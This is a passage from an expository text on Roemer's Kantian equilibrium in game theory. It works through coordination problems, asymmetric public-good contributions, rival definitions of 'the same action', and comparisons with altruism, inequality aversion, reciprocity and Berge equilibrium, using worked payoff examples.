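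Another difficulty is that a game may have several best common actions. In one of Istrate's examples, two players get 5 each if both choose C and 5 each if both choose E. If one chooses C and the other E, both have followed Roemer's rule, but they get 1 and 2, which is worse for both than any other outcome. If each tosses a coin between C and E, they expect 3.25 each, less than the 4 each they would get if both chose D, which is not a best common action.

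Istrate measures the loss from failing to coordinate in games where some common action is always at least as good for everyone as any uncoordinated outcome. If there are r equally good solutions and each of n players picks one at random, the players can end up with as little as 1/rⁿ⁻¹ of what they could have had. That is half for two players and two solutions, and 1/81 for five players and three solutions.

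Ranking payoffs second, after the rule, reduces this problem. C and E both get a mark of 1, so Bill chooses between them by payoff, picking whichever he expects Rose to pick. Homo moralis does the same if his weight is above one half but below 1. With a smaller weight he chooses D, which gets him 6 against a player who chooses C or E. A player with a weight of exactly 1 can't break the tie this way, because Rose's actual choice doesn't affect his utility.

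Communication also helps. In Game C, a shared coin could decide which player keeps both caps, and each would then expect 4 instead of 3.25. Roemer's efficiency theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it compares only strategies that players carry out separately. Istrate shows how players can simulate such a coin by each picking a random number, exchanging the numbers and acting on the sum. With this method, Platonia's twenty thinkers would each have a 5 per cent chance of the prize, and somebody would always win. But players in a one-shot game can't exchange numbers, and in Game C the loser of the toss must still give up a cap and get nothing in return.

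Efficiency can fail even among separate strategies if the game isn't monotone. Roemer's example is the battle of the sexes, in which a woman who prefers dancing and a man who prefers boxing must choose separately where to go. Each gets 1 for meeting at their own favourite event, 0.75 for meeting at the other's, 0.01 for going alone to their own favourite, and nothing for going alone to the other's.

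Roemer treats "go to my own favourite" as the players' common action. The best common probability of doing it is just over one half, which gives each player 0.44. If the woman instead always goes to the boxing and the man goes there with probability 0.6, she gets 0.45 and he gets 0.6, so both are better off. The efficiency proof doesn't apply because she gains from his going to the boxing only if she goes there too. The common strategy still gives each player more than the Nash equilibrium in which both use the same probability, where each gets about 0.43.

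If doing the same thing means going to the same place, the woman would most like both to go dancing and the man would most like both to go to the boxing, so the game has no simple Kantian equilibrium without randomising. If they used a shared coin to decide which event both would attend, each would have an expected payoff of 0.875. Istrate recommends a shared coin for a similar game in Roemer's later book, and calls Roemer's way of matching up the actions ad hoc.

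## Defining the same action for players who are not alike

Handing over a cap is the same action whoever does it, so Bill and Rose can ask "What if we both did this?" even if they value the swap differently. If Rose values Bill's cap at 1.5 instead of 2, a swap takes her from 2 to 2.5 and Bill from 2 to 3, so both still prefer a swap to both keeping their own caps. The question no longer has a clear meaning when one player has more to give than the other, or when nothing in the game pairs one player's options with the other's.

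*Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) illustrates this with two people who pay for a public good, which both enjoy no matter who pays for it. Suppose the public good is a shared garden, and Bill has an income of 1 and Rose an income of 3. Each spends some money on the garden and keeps the rest. A player's payoff is the total spent on the garden multiplied by the money that player keeps.

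If both maximise their own payoffs, Rose spends 1.5 and Bill spends nothing. Bill gets 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 and Rose gets 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it isn't efficient. The payoffs always add up to the total spent times the total kept, which is 3.75 here but would be 4 if they spent 2 of their combined 4.

Suppose each player spends the amount they would most like both to spend. That is 0.5 for Bill and 1.5 for Rose, so they follow the same rule but spend different amounts. Bill imagines a garden worth 1 and Rose imagines one worth 3, but they get one worth 2.

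### The same factor or the same amount

Roemer compares changes in players' actions instead of the actions themselves. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, no player wants everyone to scale their spending by the same factor. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts the two players spend and U is a player's payoff, then U(x₁, x₂) must be at least U(ax₁, ax₂) for each player and every factor a that both can afford. In an additive Kantian equilibrium, no player wants everyone to change their spending by the same amount.

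When both players multiply their spending by a, Bill's payoff is (x₁ + x₂) × a(1 − ax₁). This is highest when a is 1/(2x₁), so he wants no change (a = 1) only if he is spending 0.5. By the same calculation, Rose wants no change only if she is spending 1.5. So both are satisfied when each spends half their income, which gives Bill a payoff of 1 and Rose a payoff of 3. If both spent a tenth more, the garden would grow from 2 to 2.2, but Bill's payoff would fall to 0.99 and Rose's to 2.97.

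Roemer proves that such an outcome is efficient if everyone contributes something and contributions always help the other players, or always hurt them. But Bill gets 1 here, and he would get 1.5 if neither of them cooperated. Grillo thinks Bill could reasonably question whether cooperating is in his interest.

The additive version has no equilibrium in this game. The only candidate is for Bill to spend nothing and Rose to spend 2. If both players were to cut their spending, Bill would have nothing to cut, so Grillo assumes that he stays at zero. Rose would then prefer to cut hers to 1.5. A modeller could instead disallow cuts that Bill can't make. The candidate would then be an equilibrium and give each player a payoff of 2, but Rose would be worse off than in the Nash equilibrium.

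Bilodeau and Gravel proposed a definition before Roemer did. Their 2004 paper, *Voluntary provision of a public good and individual morality*, sorts the contributions of different players into classes of morally equivalent ones. A player then chooses a contribution as if everyone else would make an equivalent one. They found games in which no such moral code exists, and others in which the only one is inefficient. For public goods, they proved that a code exists and that every such code is efficient.

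Grillo points out that their proof doesn't determine which contributions are equivalent, except at the Lindahl equilibrium, a set of personal prices at which everyone wants the same amount of the public good. If Bill pays a quarter of the garden's cost and Rose pays three quarters, both want a garden worth 2. They reach this outcome if Rose's spending counts as equivalent to Bill's when it is three times as large, so Bill again spends 0.5 and gets 1.

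### Equal gains

Grillo compares what the players get instead of what they do. In his first version, two contributions are alike if together they give both players the same gain over their Nash payoffs. For the garden, this means:

(x₁ + x₂)(1 − x₁) − 1.5 = (x₁ + x₂)(3 − x₂) − 2.25

Each player chooses a contribution assuming that the other will make one that is alike. Since their gains are always equal, Bill and Rose both prefer the pair of contributions with the largest gain. Their payoffs can add up to at most 4, which is 0.25 more than in the Nash equilibrium, so each gains 0.125. Bill spends 0.1875 and gets 1.625, while Rose spends 1.8125 and gets 2.375.

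This definition of "alike" has gaps. If both spent 0.1875, each would lose about 1.2, so those amounts also count as alike. Grillo has Bill imagine the better pair, which is harmless because both players prefer it. Some amounts that Rose might spend, such as 1, have no counterpart for Bill, and Grillo assumes that she doesn't consider them.

Requiring equal gains can also prevent cooperation when players have few options. If Rose values Bill's cap at 1.5, the swap gains Bill 1 and Rose only 0.5, so handing over a cap does not count as the same action for both. Unless they choose at random, the only outcome with equal gains is both keeping their caps, so they miss a swap that both want.

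Grillo's second version avoids this. The players first agree on a target, which can be any efficient outcome that is better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium. Actions then count as alike if they give the players gains in the same proportions as the target. If the swap is the target, the proportions are 2 to 1 and both players hand over their caps. Grillo proves that players who universalise in this way can reach any such target.

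The equal-gain rule makes sense only if we can compare Bill's payoffs with Rose's. Doubling all of Rose's payoffs doesn't change her choices as a payoff maximiser, but the rule then gives Bill about 1.67 and Rose about 2.33 on the original scale. Fixed proportions avoid this comparison if the players choose the target by a method that such rescaling doesn't affect, but they have to agree on the target before they start.

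In the garden, the standard theories of bargaining all recommend the same outcome, 1.625 and 2.375, so the players would have little trouble agreeing. In other games the theories can recommend different outcomes. Grillo also considers a definition that uses only each player's ranking of outcomes. He thinks it would be very hard to find one for games like the garden, and notes that Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that two-person bargaining has no satisfactory solution of that kind.

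For the equal-gain rule, Grillo measures gains from the Nash equilibrium, where Bill enjoys a garden that Rose paid for. Bill therefore spends 19 per cent of his income and Rose spends 60 per cent of hers. Like the no-harm rule, the equal-gain rule protects what each player has at the reference point. Grillo accepts that the rule's appeal depends on whether people think that point is fair.

### Changing how the players measure their actions

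The multiplicative rule can also make both players better off if they apply it only to the part of each contribution above the Nash level, rather than to total spending. Sloev and Lianos proposed this for identical players. In the garden, that part is everything Bill spends and whatever Rose spends above 1.5. Bill then spends 0.2 and Rose spends 1.8, which gives Bill 1.6 and Rose 2.4.

In *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) prove that this method can reach any efficient outcome in which everyone contributes something. On a graph with Bill's spending on one axis and Rose's on the other, the players move along a straight line from zero if they both multiply their spending by the same factor. An outcome is a multiplicative equilibrium when this line just touches each player's indifference curve, which joins the outcomes that the player likes equally. At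 any efficient outcome where both contribute, the two curves touch and share a tangent, so we only have to move the zero point onto that tangent. For example, if Rose counts only her spending above about 1.54, the multiplicative rule produces Grillo's equal gains exactly.

In *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026), Sloev and Lianos have the players multiply the money they keep instead of the money they spend. The best factor then depends only on how much they keep in total, so any split in which they keep 2 in total is an equilibrium, provided neither keeps more than their income. For example, each could keep 1, so that Bill spends nothing and Rose spends 2.

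| What the players match | Bill spends | Rose spends | Bill's payoff | Rose's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Nash equilibrium) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Spending | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Spending above the Nash level | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Gains over the Nash payoffs | 0.1875 | 1.8125 | 1.625 | 2.375 |
| Money kept, in equal amounts | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every outcome below the first row is efficient. Sloev and Lianos see this as an advantage, because society can choose the reference point by its own idea of fairness and Kantian players can still achieve efficiency. They also suggest that firms in different countries that invest different amounts in protecting the environment may be equally Kantian but start from different reference points.

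This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If some scale can justify almost any efficient outcome, an observer has to know which scale people use before seeing what they do. In *Strategy Rescaling and the Stability of Kantian Optimization*, Sloev and Lianos themselves call the choice of scale a subjective interpretation of the game.

### Three barriers between unequal players

Sloev and Lianos use preferences equivalent to those in the garden example and present the difficulties in the order unequal players would meet them. The first is getting the poorer player to join. If the players multiply their spending, he gains only when the richer player's income is less than 1.25 times his own. Rose's income is three times Bill's, so Bill would not gain.

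The second barrier is choosing the scale on which two actions count as the same. The poorer player prefers that both keep equal amounts, and the richer one prefers that both spend the same share of their income. Sloev and Lianos claim that the richer player always prefers equal amounts to the Nash equilibrium, but this is true only while she has less than about 2.41 times the poorer player's income. In the garden example, Rose gets 2 from equal amounts and 2.25 at the Nash equilibrium, so she would refuse that scale. Bill would refuse equal shares.

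The third barrier is that if they agree to multiply the money they keep, they must then choose among all the equilibria. Sloev and Lianos suggest that players who don't expect to agree on an equilibrium may choose the cruder scale from the start, even if the other scale could be fairer.

Sloev and Lianos propose that the richer player could pay the poorer one to join. Suppose Rose gives Bill 0.6 and each then spends half of what they have. Rose gets a payoff of 2.4 and Bill gets 1.6, which is better for both than the original Nash equilibrium. But once Bill has the money, he would rather stop cooperating, because the Nash equilibrium at the new incomes gives each player about 1.78. To keep him cooperating, Rose would have to give him at least 0.78, which would leave her with less than the 2.25 she gets in the original equilibrium. So at these incomes the payment works only if Bill commits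 to cooperating before he receives it. They assume that players can make such commitments, and in their own example of a successful payment, inequality is only just above the threshold.

### Sher's objection and Salonia's axioms

These results support an objection that Sher raised in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium*. As Salonia (2025) reports in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, Sher argued that Kantian equilibria require comparing actions between people. To say that Bill and Rose both "do twice as much", we need a scale on which doing twice as much means the same thing for both. According to Sloev and Lianos, Roemer responded that Kantian reasoning presupposes symmetry. This defends the theory for identical players, but it largely abandons the claim that the theory covers people like Bill and Rose.

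Salonia treats the choice of scale as a separate part of the model. He starts with a function that matches each action of one player with an action of the other, and asks how a person must choose if he cares about the matched outcome. He proves that a person's choices satisfy five axioms exactly when he maximises a weighted average of the payoff he expects and the payoff he would get if the other player took the matching action. If the function matches each action with itself, a person who satisfies the axioms is homo moralis.

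Two of the axioms are standard. The person can rank all his actions consistently and continuously, and he isn't indifferent between all of them. Under a third, if two actions have the same results whatever the other player does, he ranks them by what would happen if the other player took the matching action.

The remaining two axioms weaken the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which says that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third option. Salonia requires this only for actions that match the same action by the other player, and for actions whose results don't depend on the other player. An experimenter can look for violations of independence in other cases. But the axioms work for any matching function, so they don't determine which one Bill and Rose should use.

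Salonia uses a simple game to show how much the names of actions matter. Two people each choose left, middle or right. Each gets 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right, and otherwise both get nothing. Someone who asks what would happen if both made the same choice picks left, even when he is sure the other person won't. If we swap the names "middle" and "right" for one player only, choosing the same name always gives each player 1, so he no longer has a reason to prefer left.

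To avoid this, Salonia proposes that actions match when they involve an equal sacrifice. Each player starts from his best outcome and measures how much payoff he would lose by switching to a given action while the other player's action stays the same. In Game A, each player's best payoff is 4 and cooperating lowers it by 1, so one player's cooperation matches the other's.

In the garden, Bill's best outcome is for Rose to spend everything while he spends nothing. Rose's best outcome is for both to spend 1. If each makes an equal sacrifice by spending more than in their own best outcome, Bill spends 0.25 and Rose spends 1.75. Bill's payoff is then 1.5 and Rose's is 2.5. This outcome is efficient, but Rose gets the whole gain.

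Equal sacrifice isn't always efficient. In a battle of the sexes where the players get 2 and 1 if they meet and nothing otherwise, it makes each of them toss a separate coin. Each then expects 0.75, which is less than either would get from meeting at the event they like less. Salonia acknowledges that the method relies on comparing utilities between people, but argues that every way of universalising needs some such comparison once players differ.

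In Alger and Weibull's method for unequal players, each player chooses a plan for both roles, as if he didn't know which role he would have. In the garden, a player who puts all his weight on the universalised payoff would choose a plan that maximises the average of the two payoffs. Every plan with total spending of 2 does this, so the method doesn't determine how the players divide the cost.

### What remains for the rule to do

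When the players are identical, Roemer's rule determines the outcome and also keeps each player from departing from it. In the garden example, the outcome depends mostly on the scale. If Bill and Rose have already agreed on a target of 1.625 and 2.375, the universalising step doesn't help them choose it.

The rule must still keep both players at the target, where Bill could raise his payoff to about 1.81 by spending nothing and Rose could raise hers to about 2.54 by spending 1.41. A rule follower makes no such change, because he considers only changes that both players make. But two people who had promised to carry out the agreement and kept their promises would also stay at the target, so keeping them there doesn't require universalising either.

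Universalising is more useful when people agree on a scale in advance and apply it to many cases. With the garden payoffs, the custom of multiplying everyone's spending by the same factor leads each player to spend half of their income, whatever the incomes are and without new negotiation. Bill can work out his part without knowing Rose's tastes, whereas the equal-gain rule requires him to know her payoffs as well as his own. The proportional custom is therefore easier to follow in a one-shot game where the players can't talk, although it leaves Bill with 1 instead of 1.5.

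## Comparing the outcomes with altruism, fairness and reciprocity

Models of other-regarding preferences can also predict that Bill hands over his cap in Game A, without assuming that he follows a rule. In these models he still picks his best reply to what he expects Rose to do, but he cares about more than his own payoff. A modeller who prefers rule rationality has to find cases where its predictions differ from theirs.

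### Altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity

Let x be Bill's payoff and y Rose's. An altruist's utility is

x + a y

where a is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for someone who values the other's payoff as highly as his own. If Rose cooperates in Game A, handing over the cap is worth 3 + 3a to Bill and keeping it is worth 4 + a. If she defects, handing it over is worth 1 + 4a and keeping it 2 + 2a. In both cases he cooperates if a is at least one half. Homo moralis, who attaches a weight k to the payoff he would get if Rose acted as he does, also needs a weight of one half. Game A therefore can't tell an altruist from a moralist.

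Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in 1999 for people who dislike inequality. Bill's utility is

x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

where α measures how much he minds having less than Rose, which we can call envy, and β how much he minds having more, which we can call guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt and that β is below 1, so nobody would throw away money just to reduce his own lead.

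If Rose cooperates in Game A, Bill gets 3 by swapping caps. If he keeps his cap, he gets 4 but ends up 3 ahead of her, which is worth 4 − 3β to him, where β measures his guilt. He therefore cooperates if β is at least one third. If Rose defects, Bill gets only 1 by handing over his cap and ends up 3 behind her, so he keeps it however guilty or envious he is. If β is at least one third for both players, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

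When Bill is unsure about Rose, he cooperates only if the probability that she will cooperate is at least (1 + 3α)/(3α + 3β). With α and β both at 1/2, this threshold is 5/6. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions it is always above 2/3, so people who dislike inequality will swap caps only if they are quite confident that the other player will too.

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from the observation that people help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. He scores the kindness of an action by comparing what it gives the other player with the best and worst that the first player could have given. In a prisoner's dilemma, handing over a cap always scores +½ and keeping it −½. Leaving out a term in Rabin's formula that doesn't affect the choice here, Bill's utility is

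x + w × (Rose's kindness) × (Bill's kindness)

where w measures how much he cares about reciprocity. If both cooperate in Game A, Bill has 3 + w/4, and he would have 4 − w/4 if he kept his cap. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if w is at least 2 for both players. If both defect, both scores are negative and their product is positive, so Bill has 2 + w/4. Being kind to someone unkind would leave him with 1 − w/4. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for every w.

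Because w is fixed, the outcome depends on the size of the payoffs. If every payoff in Game A is ten times larger, w must be at least 20. Rabin finds more generally that when the payoffs are large, his equilibria are roughly the ordinary Nash equilibria. In the models of altruism and inequality, multiplying all the payoffs by ten does not change the outcome.

A simpler kind of reciprocator cooperates when he expects enough others to. Roemer (2018), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, calls such people conditional Kantians. Each has a threshold, such as the share of the community that must recycle before he will too. Cooperation among them can be fragile. Suppose nine of ten strikers are conditional Kantians. One stays on strike only while nine others do, the next only while eight others do, and so on down to one who needs a single companion. If the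 tenth striker goes back to work, the other nine follow one by one. Roemer concludes that when strikers punish strike-breakers, this needn't mean that fear keeps most people on strike, since the punishment may be meant to deter a few payoff maximisers.

Dislike of inequality, reciprocity and the maxim "Cooperate only with cooperators" make similar predictions in Game A, but two changes to the story separate the models. First, suppose Rose has an extra 2 in her pocket before the game. If both hand over their caps, Bill has 3 and Rose has 5. If only Bill keeps his cap, he has 4 and she has 3. If Bill dislikes inequality, he now keeps his cap, because handing it over costs him 1 and puts him behind. The extra money doesn't change what an altruist, a reciprocator or a follower of Roemer's rule does. Second, suppose instead that Rose's mother hands over the cap for her. Rose has shown no kindness,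 so her kindness score is zero and a reciprocator keeps both caps. If Bill dislikes inequality, he hands his over if his guilt is at least one third, because he considers only who ends up with what.

### Where the models part

In Game B, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if Rose cooperates, Bill gives up 2 by cooperating and she gains 3. If she defects, he gives up only 1 by cooperating and she gains 4. If Bill is an altruist who gives her gain a weight of a relative to his own loss, he needs an a of at least 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, but only 1/4 to cooperate with a defector.

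Homo moralis compares the same losses with the 2 he would gain if both players cooperated instead of both defecting. This gain doesn't depend on Rose's choice, so his thresholds are closer together. The table gives the smallest weight at which each player cooperates if he can't choose at random.

| Game | Altruist, with a cooperator | Altruist, with a defector | Homo moralis, with a cooperator | Homo moralis, with a defector |
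|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 5/3 | 1/7 | 5/7 | 1/3 |

In general, an altruist cooperates with a cooperator if a is at least (T − R)/(R − S), and with a defector if a is at least (P − S)/(T − P). These thresholds match those of homo moralis whenever cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector, as in Game A.

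The altruist's 5/3 in Game C is more than 1, so even someone who values Rose's payoff as highly as his own defects if he knows she will cooperate. He would hand over his cap only if he cared more about Rose than about himself. Harsanyi's act utilitarians also defected when they knew the other player would cooperate.

In Games B and C, a moderately altruistic player oddly gives his cap to a woman who is about to cheat him, because it is worth so much to her, but not to one who trusts him. A player with a moderate bonus for doing his duty did the same. Players who dislike inequality or who reciprocate do the opposite, which is closer to how most people describe fairness.

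Suppose next that Bill thinks Rose will cooperate with probability p. In Game B, an altruist cooperates if a is at least (1 + p)/(4 − p), and homo moralis if k is at least (1 + p)/(3 + p). When p = 1/2, both thresholds are 3/7, or about 0.43. The two thresholds are equal at p = 1/2 in every prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter who pairs strangers and tells them nothing about each other may therefore have chosen conditions in which altruists and moralists look alike.

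The next table gives the predictions for Game B when the players can't randomise. The altruist and homo moralis each have a weight of 0.6, the player who dislikes inequality has envy and guilt parameters of 0.6 each, and the reciprocator has a w of 5, a little above the 4 he needs.

| Bill | Sure Rose will cooperate | Sure Rose will defect | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | Defects | Defects | Defects |
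| Altruist | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Homo moralis | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Dislikes inequality | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Reciprocator | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Puts Roemer's rule first | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

At these weights, only the payoff maximiser and the altruist defect against a known cooperator, but an altruist with a weight of 1 would cooperate in every column. Game B therefore does not distinguish a full altruist from homo moralis or the lexicographic follower.

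Raising the temptation payoff T above 5, with the other payoffs unchanged, separates some of these players. When Rose is sure to cooperate, homo moralis with a weight of 0.6 and the full altruist both defect once T is above 6. The player who dislikes inequality defects only once T is above 7.5. The lexicographic follower of Roemer's rule never defects, provided he can't choose at random.

The table's columns describe what Bill believes when he and Rose choose at the same time. If Rose moved first and Bill saw her move, his strategy would be a plan for replying to each of her possible moves, and he would have to universalise plans instead of single actions. Letting one player go first to test the table therefore changes the game for the moralist and the rule follower, but it doesn't change the altruist's reply.

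### Whether the right preferences can imitate the rule

Full altruists and followers of Roemer's rule both cooperate in Games A and B. Roemer finds that the simple Kantian equilibrium of any symmetric game would also be a Nash equilibrium if every player tried to maximise the sum of all the payoffs.

Game C is an example in which the rule prescribes a random choice. Suppose Bill is a full altruist and thinks Rose will cooperate with probability q. Handing over his cap gives an expected total of 6q + 8(1 − q), and keeping it gives 8q + 2(1 − q). These are equal when q is 0.75, which is also the probability with which Roemer's players hand over their caps. If both players are full altruists and cooperate with probability 0.75, neither can raise the expected total by acting differently.

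Roemer describes this as the Nash equilibrium of the altruists' game, but Game C has two more, in which one player hands over a cap and the other keeps both, for a total of 8. The altruists also have weaker reasons to randomise. When Rose cooperates with probability 0.75, the expected total is the same whatever Bill does, so his preferences give him no reason to draw a card. Roemer's player would strictly prefer that both players draw one.

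Suppose two people fish a lake, and each keeps a share of the catch in proportion to his labour. Roemer looked for a method of converting their self-interested utility functions into new ones, based on how well off each of them is, so that the Nash equilibria under the new functions are always the multiplicative Kantian equilibria under the old ones. His 2015 paper proved that no method does this in general when the two people differ.

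The proof that no such recipe exists starts from the efficient point, where Bill will stop fishing only if his new preferences make him value an extra fish for Rose exactly as much as one for himself. Otherwise he would work a little more or less to shift fish between them. But the recipe takes account only of how well off they are, and Bill and Rose can each be just as well off in two situations yet differ between them in how much they would gain from one more fish. The recipe would then have to give Rose's welfare two different weights at the same levels of welfare, which is impossible.

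Roemer found two exceptions. Adding up the utilities works if an extra fish adds the same amount to a person's utility however many he already has, even when people dislike work to different degrees. It also works if the two people are identical and settle on the equilibrium in which they do the same thing. He concludes that the two theories are logically distinct, but that an experiment can't be expected to separate them if it gives all participants the same preferences.

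Nearly every laboratory prisoner's dilemma is of that kind. If two strangers cooperate in Game A, each may be choosing what they would like both to do, or trying to maximise their total payoff, and their choices are consistent with both explanations. Roemer doubts that cooperators are trying to maximise the total, and conjectures that experiments would not support that explanation.

His result concerns equilibria, though, in which each player has correct beliefs about the other, so it doesn't settle what people do when an experimenter controls their beliefs. In Game C, a full altruist who knows that Rose will cooperate keeps his cap for certain, whereas Roemer's follower still draws a card. A symmetric game can therefore distinguish the theories, provided the temptation is large enough for Roemer's rule to prescribe a random choice.

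Small differences in taste also help to distinguish altruism from Roemer's rule. Suppose again that Rose values Bill's blue cap at only 0.5. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, since she would rather both kept their caps than swap. If both are full altruists, Rose hands hers over, because she loses 1 and Bill gains 2. Bill keeps his, because he would lose 1 and she would gain only 0.5. He ends up with both caps and a payoff of 4, while she has 1. If both follow Roemer's rule, Bill hands over his cap, since he would like both of them to do so, and Rose keeps hers. She then has both caps and a payoff of 2.5, while he has 1.

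A modeller can still write down preferences that fit any single case, as the table of 4s, 3s, 2s and 1s did for the rule follower in Game A. Roemer objects that the modeller has to know the cooperative solution in advance and then adjust the preferences until they produce it. That seems a fair objection to using such preferences to predict how people will play a new and complicated game. It is much weaker for Game A, where everybody can see which action is the cooperative one.

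Roemer also objects to the idea that people cooperate to get a warm glow. He feels a warm glow when his daughter masters the quadratic formula, but he taught it to her because he wanted her to know it. Choices in a game can't settle this question of motive.

A person can also be altruistic and follow Roemer's rule. Suppose each fisher cares about everyone's welfare as well as his own, and asks whether he would like all of them to change their labour by the same factor. Roemer proves that the equilibria are exactly those of selfish fishers who ask the same question. At such an equilibrium, a small common change has no first-order effect on anyone's personal utility, so concern for the others does not change the result. The reason is simpler in Games A, B and C, where both players get the same payoff when they act alike, so caring about the other only multiplies those payoffs by 1 + a.

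Roemer argues, by Occam's razor, that if people behave as his theory predicts, we should not also assume that they are altruists. But someone who thinks that cooperators are altruists playing a Nash equilibrium can argue in the same way against assuming the Kantian procedure, so the argument shows only that we don't need both assumptions.

### Altruists who make things worse

Moderate altruism reliably raises the total in Games A and B, but in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), Corts warns against generalising from such cases. He gives two reasons why people who care about each other may do worse than selfish people.

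Altruism can create a coordination problem that selfish players don't face. In Game C, defecting is best for a payoff maximiser whatever the other player does, but two full altruists each want to do the opposite of the other. If both expect the other to cooperate, they both defect and get 1 each. If both expect the other to defect, they both cooperate and get 3 each, a total of 6 instead of the 8 they would get if only one cooperated. Two followers of Roemer's rule don't need to guess what the other will do.

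The total can also fall without any coordination problem, if people care about each other but more about themselves. Suppose Bill and Rose share a workshop. He can lend her his tools or keep them, and she can look after the workshop or neglect it. Bill's payoff is listed first.

| | Rose looks after the workshop | Rose neglects it |
|---|---|---|
| Bill keeps his tools | 8, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Bill lends his tools | 7, 7 | 0, 11 |

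If both are selfish, Bill keeps his tools whatever Rose does. Rose then looks after the workshop, because that gives her 4 rather than 3. Their payoffs total 12.

Suppose each values the other's payoff at half their own. Bill prefers to lend whatever Rose does, since he values lending at 10.5 against 10 if she looks after the workshop, and at 5.5 against 2.5 if she neglects it. Once she has the tools, Rose values neglecting the workshop at 11 and looking after it at 7 + 3.5 = 10.5. Her altruism is too weak to outweigh the temptation the tools create, so she neglects it. Bill ends up with 0 and Rose with 11, a total of 11. Had they been full altruists, she would have looked after the workshop and the total would have been 14.

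Altruism can also fail in cases where Kantian reasoning helps. Suppose both players get 9 if they both choose "high", 7 if they both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently. Altruism multiplies every payoff by 1 + a, so both matching outcomes remain equilibria, and neither player in a pair choosing "low" gains by switching alone. If Bill is homo moralis and expects Rose to choose "low", then "low" is worth 7 to him and "high" is worth 9k, so he switches if his weight k is above 7/9. Alger and Weibull also find that, in coordination games in general, morality can remove inefficient equilibria but altruism can't. When a game repeats forever, they find that either motive can reduce the prospects of cooperation.

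### Players who care only about each other

The most extreme altruist would ignore his own payoff and act only for the other player. If each player's action is the best one for the other, given what the other is doing, the outcome is a Berge equilibrium, which the French mathematician Claude Berge introduced in 1957. For two players, we can find one by swapping the two payoffs in every cell of the table and finding a Nash equilibrium of the new game (Haller 2024, *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare*).

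In every prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the other player's payoff, from S to R if she cooperates and from P to T if she defects. Cooperating is therefore dominant for players who want to maximize each other's payoffs, and mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium. Rabin calls Berge equilibria "mutual-max" outcomes in his account of fairness, and proves that any mutual-max outcome that is also a Nash equilibrium is a fairness equilibrium.

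Haller gives an example in which this selflessness makes both players worse off. A couple have one ticket to a sold-out concert, and each must decide whether to go out or stay at home. If both go out, they have dinner together, which is worth 4 to each. If both stay in, they get 3 each. If only one goes out, that one hears the concert and gets 8, while the other gets 2. Two selfish people both go out and get 4 each, whereas two people who care only about each other both stay in, hoping the other will use the ticket, and get 3 each.

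The first player to stay in would give up 2 and the other would gain 4, which looks like a good deal. But when the second player stays in as well, that player gives up 5 and the first gains only 1. After both sacrifices, each has 3 instead of 4.

Roemer's rule avoids this. Each partner would like both to go out, which gives them 4 each. If they can randomise, each goes out with probability 2/3 and expects 4.33. The best common strategy is never worse than an equilibrium in which both do the same thing, and Berge equilibrium has no similar guarantee. So a person who wants a general rule for treating others well, and can't tell in advance what kind of game will come up, has some reason to prefer universalising to pure selflessness.

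Ünveren, Donduran and Barokas (2023), in *On self- and other-regarding cooperation*, compared Berge and Kantian equilibrium across all two-player games of certain broad types. They found that in symmetric games a Pareto efficient Berge equilibrium is also a Kantian equilibrium, apart from special cases that a tiny change in the payoffs would remove. In asymmetric games the two generally differ. Haller summarises these results and adds that he knows of no experiments on Berge equilibrium itself.

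*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* concludes from this that the two norms are observationally equivalent in social dilemmas. That is true of Games A and B, where both norms lead to mutual cooperation, but not of Game C if the players can choose at random. There, Berge players hand over their caps for certain and get 3 each, while Roemer's players draw cards and expect 3.25 each. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only efficient Berge equilibria, because the Berge equilibrium in Game C is inefficient.

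Haller also describes an application by Crettez and Musy in which the players differ. Several countries want to have the same law, but each wants it to be close to its own traditions. At a Berge equilibrium all the countries adopt the same law, because the others serve each country best by copying what it does. But there are infinitely many such equilibria, and the theory gives no basis for deciding whose tradition should prevail. If the countries instead ask whether they would like everybody to shift their laws by the same amount, they never end up with the same law, because such a shift leaves the distances between the laws unchanged.

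The two ideas also differ when someone can design the game. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* considers a planner who doesn't know what people want and must write rules, such as a voting procedure, whose equilibria always give the outcomes she is aiming for. If the people are Berge players who may have any strict preferences, and she wants to avoid outcomes that everyone would like to replace with another, the only goal she can achieve is to give one fixed person his favourite outcome every time. This is because in a Berge equilibrium the others are already doing the best they can for each person. The rules must meet this condition for every person and every possible set of preferences, and these requirements conflict unless one person always gets his way.

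The planner can do better with three or more selfish people, for instance by letting one person choose who will decide. Roemer has shown that in economies like the fishing lake, the planner can also obtain an efficient division in proportion to labour if people follow his Kantian procedure. Neither result applies to Bill and Rose, because nobody is redesigning their game.

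## Testing in experiments whether cooperators follow a rule

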